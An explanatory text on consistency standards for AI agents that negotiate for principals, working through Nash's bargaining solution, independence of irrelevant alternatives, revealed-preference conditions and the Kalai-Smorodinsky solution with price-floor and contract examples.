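# Consistency standards for AI agents that negotiate for different principals

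## Bargaining through an agent: the basic concepts

A consistency standard for a negotiating AI agent is a rule about how the deals it reaches may change when the range of possible deals changes. Suppose an agent is bargaining over a price for its owner, and partway through someone rules out some of the prices. The agent may then settle on a different price than it otherwise would have, which can be a sensible response to the new situation or a fault. Telling which requires some theory, most of which comes from cooperative bargaining theory, a branch of game theory that Nash (1950) founded in *The Bargaining Problem*.

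### Principal, agent and counterpart

The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent negotiates. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for anyone who deploys an AI agent, including a shopper with an assistant and a platform whose service agents deal with customers. The counterpart is the other party to the negotiation, which may be a human or another agent with its own principal. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes how his AI assistant found a cheaper internet plan and offered to phone the provider and ask for the retention team. The columnist is the principal, the assistant is the agent and the provider is the counterpart.

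People delegate to AI agents for the same reasons they hire human ones. Shahidi and colleagues write that an agent's time may be cheaper, the agent may be more skilled, and sometimes the buyer wants to hide their identity. But an AI agent can collect and compare many quotes at once for far less than a human intermediary would charge.

### Deals as pairs of numbers

Bargaining theory represents each possible agreement between two parties as a pair of numbers, the utility each party would get from it. The set of all these pairs is the feasible set. The pair that the parties get if they make no deal is the disagreement point, which Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls the status quo.

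Nash's example is a barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and Nash gives each object a utility for each man. Each of the nine objects can end up with either man, so there are 512 possible outcomes, and each can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are Bill's gain and Jack's gain. If Bill trades everything except the box for the pen, the toy and the knife, he gives up objects worth 8 to him and receives objects worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. This trade is the point (12, 5), and no trade is the point (0, 0).

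The disagreement point differs from the other points in that any party can bring it about alone, while an agreement needs everyone's consent, as Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. This is why an agreement is usually required to leave no party worse off than it would be with no deal. The literature calls this requirement individual rationality.

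The theory also lets the parties agree on lotteries. A couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and each then expects the average of the two payoffs. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a barter of nine objects, they fill in the gaps between the 512 dots. Real negotiators may or may not accept a lottery over contract terms, and an agent choosing from a short list of contracts usually has no option to use a lottery.

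Three more definitions complete the vocabulary:

- An agreement is efficient (or Pareto optimal) if no other feasible agreement makes one party better off without making the other worse off.
- The ideal point is the pair made of the best that each party could get from any feasible deal that leaves the other no worse off than no deal. Kıbrıs calls it the aspiration point. The parties can rarely reach it, because each one's best deal is usually a poor one for the other.
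- A bargaining solution is a rule that picks an agreement for every feasible set and disagreement point.

Because the last definition contains the words "for every", consistency is a property of a rule, or of an agent that behaves as though it followed one, not of a single deal. Checking for it requires comparing at least two bargaining problems.

Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read such a rule. The positive reading treats it as a description of what rational bargainers will agree on, to be judged by how well it fits real negotiations. The normative reading treats it as a prescription, much like an arbitrator's award, to be judged by whether the outcomes it prescribes are good. Kıbrıs puts Nash in the positive camp, which seems right about his intentions, though Nash also writes of "fair bargains". A developer who wants to predict what two AI agents will agree on needs the positive reading.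 Anyone who calls a shift in the agreement a fault is using the normative reading, and has to explain why the rule should be followed.

### What a utility scale measures

The numbers in these pairs represent preferences between gambles rather than amounts of satisfaction. Nash took this notion of utility from von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. If no deal scores 0 and a person's best deal scores 1, a middling deal scores 0.7 when she finds it exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best deal and a 30 per cent chance of no deal.

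The scale records one person's preferences, including her attitude to risk. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, because if u is a correct utility function for someone, then so is au + b for any positive a. Nash fixes the zero by setting the value of making no deal to 0 for both parties, but each party's unit can still be chosen separately. We can therefore say that Jack gains more from one swap than from another, but we can't conclude from Bill's gain of 12 and Jack's gain of 5 that Bill did better out of the barter, because halving all of Bill's numbers would describe his preferences equally well.

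Kıbrıs shows how a bargaining rule can go wrong if it depends on the units in which utility is measured. In his example, the European Union bargains with a candidate country over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on European goods. The Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, so a rule that equalises their gains sets the tariff at 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoffs to 2(1 − t) does not change its preferences, but the same rule now sets the tariff at 2/3, which is worse for the Union. Many theorists therefore require scale invariance, the condition that rescaling one party's utility does not change the actual agreement. Anyone who wants to equalise gains has to defend the comparison between the parties on other grounds.

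Attitudes to risk, by contrast, are a real difference between parties. In another version of the tariff example, the candidate's payoff is the square root of t. The candidate then values half the tariff at about 0.71 of the full tariff, so it would rather have half for certain than toss a coin for all or nothing. The possible tariffs are the same as before, but the feasible set of payoffs has a different shape, so a bargaining solution may pick a different tariff.

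Nash observes that money can stand in for utility as long as the person values each extra unit about equally over the range in question. This is a reasonable approximation for small stakes, and the example below relies on it.

### A price with a floor under it

A seller has an item that costs her 100. A buyer values it at 110. If they trade at a price p, the seller gains p − 100 and the buyer gains 110 − p. If they don't trade, both get 0. Each has an agent that bargains for them. Now suppose a rule forbids any price below 105.

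| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Open under a floor of 105? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 100 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Price 102 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Price 105 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Price 108 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Price 110 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Before the floor is introduced, the two gains add up to 10 whenever there is a trade. With lotteries between trading and not trading, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the ideal point, (10, 10), is not feasible. Every price from 100 to 110 is efficient, so efficiency alone cannot determine the price. It rules out only walking away or trading with probability less than one. But the two sides' positions are symmetric, so a rule that is efficient and treats symmetric positions alike must pick 105, which gives each side a gain of 5.

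The floor removes every deal that gives the buyer more than 5, so the triangle shrinks to one with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 5). The disagreement point does not change, and the price of 105 is still allowed. But the ideal point drops from (10, 10) to (10, 5), and the two positions are no longer symmetric.

Much of bargaining theory since Nash is a disagreement about whether the agreed price should now change. Nobody had agreed on any of the prices that the floor removed, which is a reason to leave the price at 105. But all of those prices were better for the buyer, and his agent can no longer hold out for 102 or point to it as a concession the seller might have made.

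The example assumes that both agents know the seller's 100 and the buyer's 110. Nash assumed this too, along with equal bargaining skill and highly rational parties. Real negotiations often break these assumptions. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models agents that hold different estimates of the item's value, and finds that even a shared rule of equal gains can then prevent a trade. In the example above, a seller's agent that wrongly puts the buyer's value at 124 will propose 112 as the even split, and the buyer's agent will refuse, although there were 10 units of gain to share. An observer who sees only the offers could easily conclude that the seller's agent has an erratic standard, when it is applying its standard consistently to a bad estimate.

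The example also doesn't specify where the floor came from. It could be a law, a marketplace policy or an order from the seller to her own agent. In Nash's model the source makes no difference, because two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point are the same problem. Kıbrıs reports that critics have attacked the theory on this point. Their criticism has merit when applied to agents, because a buyer's agent has good reason to treat a legal minimum as fixed but to test whether a floor announced by the seller is really a floor.

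Finally, the disagreement point has to stay fixed, which is easy to get wrong in practice. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes the company's own demonstration of a coded arbiter that sets prices between AI agents. The arbiter chooses the price halfway between the lowest the seller will accept and the highest the buyer will pay. In this simple setting, that is the Nash solution (the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over disagreement). With limits of 910 and 1,000, the price is 955. But if the catalogue price is lower than the buyer's limit, the arbiter uses the catalogue price instead of that limit. A catalogue price of 960 would thus lower the price to 935, even though both sides could still agree to 955.

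Whether this is a fault depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the catalogue price is only a cap on what the two may agree, the arbiter has let the loss of unchosen deals change the price, as in the floor example but with a cap instead of a floor. If the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere for 960, he gains 40 even when the talks fail. The disagreement point has then moved, and the halfway rule should give 935. The arbiter's formula is the same in both cases, so its output alone doesn't show whether the price is right.

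### Three things called consistent

People call a negotiating agent "consistent" in at least three senses, and an agent can pass in one and fail in another.

The simplest sense of consistency concerns one agent's choices across menus, where a menu is the list of options the agent faces on one occasion. Suppose a buyer's agent picks a one-year contract from a list of three, then picks the two-year contract once the third option is removed. Unless the third option carried information about the other two, the change looks like a fault. A tester can check for it without a counterpart.

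Even if each agent chooses consistently, their agreement may not hold steady when the feasible set changes, which is the issue in the price floor example. Suppose a seller's agent always picks the highest price available and a buyer's agent always picks the lowest. Both are consistent. With the floor in place, the seller's agent wants 110 and the buyer's agent wants 105, and their separate preferences don't determine where between the two they will settle. If the agreed price moves from 105 to 107, the cause may be either agent or the way they trade concessions, and attributing the change to one agent requires further evidence.

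Another concept is an agent's fidelity to its principal's instructions. These may be loose, like the requests about bargaining style that employees gave their Claude agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), or hard limits that software enforces, like the spending caps and minimum gains in Xie's model. If a buyer sets a cap of 108, his agent is faithful to that instruction whether it pays 105 or 107. Fidelity can even require the price to change. If both principals tell their agents to settle at the midpoint of the permitted prices, obedient agents will agree on 105 without the floor and 107.50 with it.

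Fidelity is also the hardest of the three to assess, because instructions are seldom complete. Shahidi and colleagues separate two sources of error: principals can't fully state what they want, and agents misread what principals do state. A house seller may only have to weigh price against speed, but a buyer cares about schools, commuting time, light and a dozen other things, most of which he will never write down. If his agent's choice changes with the list of houses, the change may reflect a preference he forgot to mention. Loyalty to one principal also doesn't settle what an agent owes the other side. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party.

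"Consistency" also has a technical meaning in bargaining theory. *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* (Thomson, 2020) defines it as the requirement that when some parties leave with their shares, the solution to the remaining problem should give those who stay the same shares as before. *Stability and the Nash solution* (Lensberg, 1988) uses this condition under the name "stability". The condition concerns changes in the set of parties rather than in the set of possible deals, and it restricts almost nothing when there are only two parties. The discussion of negotiating agents that follows uses "consistency" in a different sense.

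## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Nash's theory leaves the price in the floor example at 105 because of an axiom now called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the agreement. This is probably the most disputed of Nash's assumptions when applied to two parties with opposed interests, so it helps to begin with a single chooser, for whom it is hard to dispute.

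### One chooser and three contracts

Suppose a buyer's agent chooses among contracts of one, two and three years, and the menu may contain all three or any two of them. If several contracts seem equally good, the agent may name more than one. Economists use three conditions to judge whether its choices fit together:

- Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha: if the agent chooses a contract from a menu, it also chooses that contract from any smaller menu that still includes it.
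- Expansion consistency, Sen's property beta: if the agent chooses two contracts from a menu as equally good, then from any larger menu it chooses both or neither.
- The weak axiom of revealed preference: if the agent chooses x from a menu that includes y, then whenever it chooses y from a menu that includes x, it chooses x as well.

| Menu | Agent with a fixed ranking | Agent that fails alpha | Agent that fails only beta |
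|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 years | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 and 3 years | 1 | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| 2 and 3 years | 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 |

The agent that fails alpha picks one year from the full menu but switches to two years when the three-year contract is removed. The last agent, whose choices come from *Decision Theory*, passes alpha because the one-year contract is still among its choices on both smaller menus that include it. But it treats one and two years as equally good when they are the only options, then rejects two years when the three-year contract is added. Both agents violate the weak axiom because each will take two years when one year is available, yet takes one year and rejects two when the menu has all three.

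An agent with one fixed ranking can't make any of these mistakes. If one year is at the top of the full menu, nothing on a smaller menu can be above it. If two contracts tie, they still tie when a third arrives, so either both are at the top or neither is. And if x is at least as good as y on one menu, it is at least as good as y on every menu. The converse also holds. Schenone (2023) describes it as a foundational result, going back to Arrow and Sen, that choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking explains them. (Complete means that the ranking compares every pair of options. Transitive means that if x is above y and y is above z, x is above z.)

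The converse depends on which menus the agent has faced. Suppose a tester shows the agent only pairs of contracts, and it picks a one-year contract over a two-year one, two years over three, and three years over one. No ranking fits these choices, but they don't violate the weak axiom, because no two options appear together on more than one menu. A menu of all three would produce a violation, since the agent would have rejected whichever contract it picked there in one of the pairs. The classical results assume that menus of two and three options are available. *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem* (He, 2012) objects that people often can't observe choices from such small menus. It shows that the conditions of Arrow, Sen and others are still equivalent on other collections of menus that have certain structural properties.

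### Nash's condition

For a bargaining solution f, write f(S) for the agreement it picks from the feasible set S. Nash assumed the following, which he numbered 7 and did not name:

If S ⊆ T, the disagreement point is the same in both problems, and f(T) lies in S, then f(S) = f(T).

IIA is property alpha applied to a pair of bargainers instead of a single chooser. Property beta adds nothing here because a bargaining solution picks exactly one agreement, so it never produces ties. Peters and Wakker (1991) point out in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences* that the weak axiom is the same condition as IIA. To see why, suppose a rule picks x from one set in which y was available, and y from another set in which x was available. Both deals lie in the overlap of the two sets, which is itself a bargaining problem. By IIA, the solution of the overlap must be x, because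 the rule picked x from the first set, and also y, because it picked y from the second, so x and y must be the same deal.

Without the clause about the disagreement point, IIA would conflict with Nash's other assumptions. The clause is easy to overlook because Nash always sets that point to zero. The price example shows the conflict if we ignore what happens when there is no trade. Without the floor, the two positions are symmetric, and a rule that treats the parties alike picks 105. With a floor of 105, the efficient deals run along a line from (5, 5) to (10, 0). If nothing fixes the seller's zero, we can subtract 5 from all her gains. The line then runs from (0, 5) to (5, 0), which is symmetric again, with its midpoint at a price of 107.50. Equal treatment now requires 107.50, but IIA requires 105. Fixing the disagreement point removes the conflict, because subtracting 5 from the seller's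 gains also moves the no-deal outcome to (−5, 0), so the two positions are no longer symmetric.

### Arrow's condition of the same name

Kenneth Arrow used the name IIA for a different condition in social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual rankings, such as those of voters, into a collective one. His condition requires that when members' preferences over a fixed set of options change, the group's ranking of any two options still depend only on how each member ranks those two. Nash's condition instead holds preferences fixed and changes the set of options.

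A points vote can violate Arrow's condition. Suppose five people rank x, y and z, giving 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Three rank x first, y second and z last, and the other two rank y first, z second and x last, so y wins by 7 points to 6. If those two move z to last place, x gains 2 points and wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their ranking of x relative to y.

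Nash's bargaining solution satisfies his own independence condition but not Arrow's. Suppose one deal gives the two parties gains of (2, 8) and another gives them (5, 4). The products of the gains are 16 and 20, so Nash's rule selects the second deal. If the second party then finds an outside option worth 3 to him, the gains over having no deal become (2, 5) and (5, 1). The products are now 10 and 5, so the rule selects the first deal, even though each party still ranks the two deals as before and only the value of a third outcome, having no deal, has changed.

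"IIA" means different things in voting and bargaining, so a developer evaluating agents might read that no reasonable voting rule can satisfy it and wrongly conclude that no bargaining rule can either. Luce's axiom about the odds between two options, which applies to choosers who behave partly at random, also goes by this name. Wakker (1989) uses the label "individual independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a version that applies to one chooser and allows ties. It requires that if options are removed from a menu and some of the originally chosen ones remain, the chooser picks exactly those from the smaller menu.

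### Nash's theorem

Nash proved that only one bargaining solution satisfies four axioms:

1. Efficiency, in the sense defined earlier.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same when the parties swap places, they get equal gains.
3. Scale invariance: the choice of utility units does not matter.
4. IIA.

That rule is the Nash solution. It maximises the product of the parties' gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), over all feasible deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal. Here u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities from no deal. Nash built scale invariance into his set-up by treating the units of utility as arbitrary, rather than listing it as a separate axiom.

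In Nash's barter between Bill and Jack, the solution is the trade described earlier, with gains of (12, 5) and a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball as well as the box, the gains would be (14, 4) and the product 56. Rescaling Bill's utility by half reduces the products to 30 and 28, so the first trade still has the larger product.

It is easy to check that the product rule satisfies the axioms. Raising one party's gain without lowering the other's raises the product whenever both gains are positive. Swapping the parties leaves every product the same, and changing a unit multiplies all the products by the same number. If a deal has the largest product in T, no deal in a subset of T can beat it. The harder part is to show that no other rule satisfies all four axioms, and Nash's proof takes less than a page. It goes as follows, for any feasible set S that offers both parties some gain:

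1. Set each party's utility from no deal to zero and find the deal in S with the largest product u₁u₂. Only one deal can have it, since if two different deals shared the largest product, a coin toss between them would have a larger one.
2. Choose the units so that this deal becomes the point (1, 1). Scale invariance permits this.
3. Show that no point in S has u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. Suppose there were such a point, (1 + a, 1 + b), with a + b above zero. Because S is convex, it would also contain the point a small fraction t of the way there from (1, 1). The product at that point is 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab, which is more than 1 when t is small enough. But 1 is the largest product in S, so no such point exists.
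4. Draw a large square T around S, with one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, so that T is symmetric between the parties.
5. Solve T. Symmetry puts its solution where the gains are equal, and efficiency puts it on the outer edge, so the solution is (1, 1).
6. Go back from T to S. S is part of T and contains (1, 1), so by IIA the solution of S is also (1, 1). This is the only step that uses IIA.
7. Return to the original units. The solution is the deal with the largest product.

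The first five steps solve only an artificial problem, the square, which includes deals that were not available to the parties. Step 6 applies the same solution to the real problem. Anyone who thinks the extra deals would have affected the outcome has a reason to reject the proof at this step.

### The price with and without the floor

The price-floor example uses nearly the same argument as step 6. Without the floor, symmetry and efficiency give a price of 105. The floor rules out some deals but not that one, so by IIA the price stays at 105.

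This matches the products, which are 16 at a price of 102, 25 at 105, 21 at 107 and 16 at 108. The floor removes only prices with products below 25. A floor of 107 would rule out 105 itself, so IIA would not apply, and the Nash solution would move to 107, the remaining price with the highest product. As the floor rises from 100, the price therefore stays at 105 until the floor reaches it and then rises with the floor.

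IIA does not by itself make 105 the right price. Consider a rule that raises the seller's gain to the fourth power, multiplies it by the buyer's gain, and picks the price that maximises the result. It picks 108 with or without the floor, giving the seller 8 and the buyer 2. This rule satisfies IIA, efficiency and scale invariance, and fails only symmetry. An agent that passes every test of IIA may therefore still follow a standard that heavily favours one side.

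### The case for the condition

Nash defended IIA by supposing that the parties would agree that f(T) is a fair bargain when every deal in T is open to them. They should then also be willing to make a weaker agreement, "of lesser restrictiveness" in his words, to ignore the deals outside some smaller set S that contains f(T). Once they have done so, S is the problem they face, and f(T) should be the fair bargain in S too.

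In practice, the argument means that the agreement should not depend on how broadly the problem was first defined. Two agents may start with every price between 100 and 110, or with a template that lists only prices from 103 to 108. They may also settle the delivery date first, which rules out some prices. Under IIA, narrowing the options in these ways does not change the agreement, as long as the deal they would have chosen from the wider range is still available and the consequences of failure are the same. A rule without this property needs someone to decide which hypothetical deals count as part of the problem, and in a negotiation in ordinary language there may be no good way to decide.

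IIA also limits what a party can gain by editing the list. Under the rule that picks the midpoint of the permitted range, a seller who inserts a floor of 105 raises the price from 105 to 107.50, even though she has removed only deals that nobody was going to make. Under the Nash solution, she gains nothing from that floor. The protection is incomplete, since a floor of 107 still gets her 107. But to gain anything, she has to rule out the deal the parties would otherwise have made, and the buyer is more likely to notice and object to that.

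Another argument for IIA is that a rule obeying it treats the two parties as if they had a single joint ranking of the deals and always took the best one available. IIA for two parties would then have the same justification as alpha for one. Whether this is true depends on what "ranking" means, and Peters and Wakker worked out the details.

### When a rule amounts to a joint ranking

Peters and Wakker say that a rule reveals a preference for x over y if it picks x from some feasible set that also contains y. Their first result is that a rule satisfies IIA if and only if it always picks the deal that beats every other available deal in such a pairwise preference relation. This clarifies Nash's phrase about lesser restrictiveness, because parties settling on x from a smaller set have to agree that x beats fewer alternatives.

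A pairwise relation can contain a cycle, in which case it isn't a ranking. For two parties, efficiency and IIA together rule out cycles of up to three deals but not longer ones. Peters and Wakker construct a rule that selects (9, 1) over (4, 8), (4, 8) over (8, 4), (8, 4) over (1, 9), and (1, 9) over (9, 1). The rule satisfies IIA on every problem, but because of this cycle, no joint ranking could produce its choices.

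Their example needs a discontinuous rule, which maximises the first party's gain in some regions and the second party's in others, so a tiny change in the feasible set can produce a large change in the agreement. If a two-party rule is efficient and continuous, meaning that small changes in the feasible set cause only small changes in the agreement, the cycles disappear. The rule then satisfies IIA exactly when it maximises some numerical function of the two gains. This function increases in each party's gain and favours compromise, in that an even lottery between two deals with the same score scores higher than either. Nash's product is one such function, and the tilted version that gave a price of 108 is another.

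The claim about a joint ranking is correct for two parties under fairly mild conditions, but it does not extend to three. Peters and Wakker adapt an example that the economist David Gale devised for consumers choosing among three goods, and obtain a three-party rule that is efficient, continuous and consistent with IIA but whose choices still cycle. With three or more parties, a joint ranking requires the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids cycles of every length. They also report that for any number k, a rule can avoid all cycles of up to k deals and still have a longer one. Anyone testing agents that negotiate for a buyer, a seller and a carrier therefore cannot infer a joint ranking from the absence of simple reversals.

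The results also assume convex feasible sets, so that lotteries between deals are possible. Ok and Zhou (1999), in *Revealed group preferences on non-convex choice problems*, drop this assumption and find that no continuous rule that picks a single deal can be fully efficient on every problem. They recover a joint ranking only by letting the rule pick several deals and adding a mild requirement in favour of compromise.

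Even where a joint ranking exists, it comes from the rule. A buyer's agent that prefers one year to two has a reason to do so whatever other contracts are available. In the price example, however, the seller and the buyer rank the prices in exactly opposite orders, and neither ranks 105 first. Saying that the pair ranks 105 first only means that the rule selects it. Peters and Wakker suggest that the more basic idea behind Nash's intuition may be that two players can count as one decision unit, to which standards of consistency apply. A critic can accept all their theorems and still deny that a buyer and a seller form such a unit.

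### Unchosen deals as bargaining chips

The main objection to IIA is that a deal can affect a negotiation without being chosen. Before the price floor is imposed, the buyer's agent can offer to stop asking for 102 if the seller's agent stops asking for 108. The floor rules out 102, but the seller's agent can still ask for 108. Under IIA, removing 102 should not change the outcome if it would not have been chosen anyway, even though the buyer's agent has lost the only concession it had to offer.

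Critics raised a version of this objection within a few years of Nash's paper, based on what the parties can reasonably hope for. Suppose the parties agree on 105 with the floor in place, then learn that the floor does not apply. The buyer might well argue that he now deserves a better price, since far better deals for him have become possible.

IIA alone doesn't rule out this argument. When new deals become available, IIA allows the agreement either to stay the same or to move to one of the new deals, so the price could fall to 103. Symmetry prevents that fall by fixing the price at 105 when there is no floor. For the floor to cost the buyer anything, the price with the floor would then have to be above 105, which IIA forbids. The critic therefore has to say that losing unchosen deals should make a party worse off.

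One response is that the buyer could never have counted on many of the low prices that the floor removes. At a price of 100, for example, the seller gains nothing and would be just as happy to walk away. This is convincing for prices close to 100 but less so for 104, which the floor also removes, because the seller would lose a gain of 4 if the talks failed.

A better response is that the buyer could not have imposed any of the lost deals, such as a price of 102, because every deal needs the seller's consent. All he can do alone is refuse to trade, and the floor changes neither that option nor its value. On this view, a party's power lies in what it can do without an agreement, and the theory should represent that power in the disagreement point. Threats that go beyond a simple refusal need separate treatment. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) provides it by extending Nash's earlier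 theory to situations where threats can play a role.

Still, negotiators do trade concessions, and whether the lost deals matter depends on how they trade them. Suppose each agent opens with its best permitted price and they concede in equal steps. Without the floor, they start at 110 and 100 and meet at 105. With the floor, they start at 110 and 105 and meet at 107.50. The bargaining-chip objection is correct for these agents, because the buyer's agent does worse when its opening offer is less extreme.

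Suppose the agents follow a concession rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each works out what fraction of its gain it would give up by accepting the other side's offer, and the one with the smaller fraction concedes. The fraction is the largest risk of breakdown the agent should accept by holding out. With the floor, the seller's agent opens at 110 and the buyer's at 105. By accepting 105, the seller would give up 5 of her 10, or half. By accepting 110, the buyer would give up all of his 5. So the seller's agent concedes, perhaps to 108. She would then give up 3 of 8 by accepting 105, and he would give up 3 of 5 by accepting 108, so her agent concedes again. At 106 the fractions are one sixth and one fifth, and her agent concedes once more. They end at 105, the same price as without the floor.

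These agents are bargaining hard for their own sides, and the floor makes no difference to the result. The objection therefore holds for only some ways of bargaining. A tester who sees the price move to 107.50 has learned something about how the agents concede, but has not yet found a mistake by either of them.

Defenders of IIA can also reply that the condition describes a fair arbitrator, not a contest of strength. An arbitrator who has judged 105 to be the fair price between 100 and 110 has already compared it with 106, 107 and 108. If someone then rules out the prices below 105, those comparisons still stand. If the seller ruled them out, raising the price would reward her for it. According to the bargaining-chip objection, the price floor will hurt the buyer, but an arbitrator can accept this and see it as a reason to protect him.

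This reply seems sound, but it gives up the claim that we can use IIA to predict what two self-interested agents will agree on. It suits a neutral program that sets a price for both sides, such as Cognizant's coded arbiter, much better than an agent that works for one of them. It also assumes that the arbitrator judges deals by comparing them with one another. An arbitrator might think that fairness depends partly on the most each party could have gained. The floor halves the buyer's largest possible gain and leaves the seller's unchanged, so such an arbitrator would have a principled reason to raise the price. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to those maximums, is the best-known rule of this kind.

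## Monotonicity when options are added

IIA mainly restricts what may happen when deals disappear. When someone adds a contract, IIA allows the parties to move to it even if one of them ends up worse off than before. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed different axioms and a different solution in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). According to *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), they objected that Nash's rule lacks monotonicity, which is roughly the property that better opportunities never leave a party worse off.

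### A new contract that leaves the client worse off

Suppose a supplier and a client both get 0 if they make no deal. Their possible contracts, and lotteries over them, form a feasible set T with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (7.5, 7.5) and (0, 10), with the supplier's gain listed first. T is symmetric, and its Nash solution is (7.5, 7.5), where the product of their gains is 56.25.

A lawyer then drafts one more contract, worth 10 to the supplier and 7 to the client. With lotteries that include it, the feasible set becomes S, which has corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 7) and (0, 10) and contains all of T. The old agreement is no longer efficient, because a lottery with a three-quarters chance of the new contract and a one-quarter chance of the client's favourite gives (7.5, 7.75).

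The client's opportunities have improved. For example, if the supplier insists on a gain of 9, the most the client can get has risen from 3 to 7.3. But the largest product in S is 70, at (10, 7), so the Nash solution moves there and the client's gain falls from 7.5 to 7. This is a real loss even without comparing his utility with the supplier's, because both numbers are on his own utility scale and his preferences haven't changed. IIA doesn't apply to the move because (10, 7) was not in T.

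Zeuthen's concession rule explains why the Nash solution moves this way. The supplier would give up a quarter of her 10 by going back to (7.5, 7.5), while the client would give up only one fifteenth of his 7.5 by accepting (10, 7). The client concedes because his proportional loss is smaller. This is a plausible prediction about two hard bargainers, since the new contract helps one side a lot and hurts the other only a little.

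It is less attractive as a standard for agents. Suppose only the client's agent has noticed that the new contract is possible. Mentioning it would leave the agent's principal 0.5 worse off, while keeping quiet would leave the supplier 2.5 worse off. A marketplace that wants agents to propose useful contracts has a reason to avoid a rule under which they can lose by doing so.

### Individual monotonicity and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

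Kalai and Smorodinsky's remedy is an axiom called individual monotonicity. Write a₁(S) and a₂(S) for the coordinates of the ideal point, and g(S, x) for the most the client can gain in S when the supplier gains at least x. The axiom, stated for the client, is:

Suppose problems S and T have the same disagreement point, that a₁(S) = a₁(T), and that g(S, x) ≥ g(T, x) for every x. Then f₂(S) ≥ f₂(T).

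The same condition applies with the parties swapped. The axiom requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows in its favour and the other party's best possible result stays the same. S and T meet these conditions for both parties, since each can get at most 10 in either set. A rule that satisfies the axiom must therefore give each party at least as much in S as in T, and the Nash solution does not.

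Kalai and Smorodinsky showed that if we keep efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replace IIA with individual monotonicity, only one rule remains. To find its agreement, draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and take the last feasible point on it. As a formula, it is the efficient deal at which

(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

Each party thus gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In T that fraction is 75 per cent, which gives (7.5, 7.5). In S the ideal point is still (10, 10), so the gains must again be equal. The upper edge of S is the line u₂ = 10 − 0.3u₁, and equal gains on that line are 10/1.3, or about 7.69. The new contract raises each party's gain by about 0.19.

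The proof of uniqueness is about as short as Nash's:

1. Set both parties' utility from no deal to zero, and choose the units so that each party's best result is 1. Scale invariance permits this. The ideal point is now (1, 1), and the line towards it leaves S at some point (k, k).
2. Construct a smaller problem R with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). R is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency its solution is (k, k).
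3. Go from R to S. Each party's best result is 1 in both, and S offers each of them at least as much as R does for any given gain to the other. Applying individual monotonicity once for each party, we find that neither can get less than k in S.
4. Check that no deal in S other than (k, k) gives both parties at least k. If one did, S would also contain lotteries between that deal and one of the parties' best deals, and some of these would lie further along the diagonal than (k, k), which was supposed to be the last feasible point. So the solution of S is (k, k).

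Nash's proof starts from an artificial problem with more deals than the real one, while this proof starts from one with fewer, so the doubtful step is different. Here the critic has to ask whether adding deals between the two extremes should harm neither side. A defender of Nash will say that the client ought to accept the contract worth (10, 7).

The last step of the proof works only for two parties. Suppose a seller, a buyer and a carrier can choose between contracts with gains of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), or toss a coin between them. Each party's best possible gain is 1, so every point on the line to the ideal point gives them equal gains. But the carrier always gains as much as the other two combined, so the only feasible point with equal gains is no deal. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extends and modifies the rule to avoid this problem. His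 solution maximizes the smallest fraction of its best gain that any party receives, then the next smallest, and so on, which here gives the coin toss. Imai singles out this solution using individual monotonicity and a weaker form of IIA that applies only when removing options leaves the ideal point unchanged.

### What the rule does to the price floor

In the price example, the floor of 105 halves the buyer's largest possible gain, so equal fractions require the seller to gain twice as much as the buyer. Their gains add up to 10, so the seller gets about 6.67 and the buyer gets about 3.33, at a price of about 106.67.

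This violates IIA, since the floor still permits 105. It happens because the formula uses the ideal point, which depends on the buyer's best deal, a price of 100. Nobody expected the seller to accept that price, but it helped determine what counted as the buyer's fair fraction, so removing it changes the agreement. No efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule can satisfy both IIA and individual monotonicity, because the only such rule that satisfies IIA is the Nash solution, which fails individual monotonicity when S replaces T.

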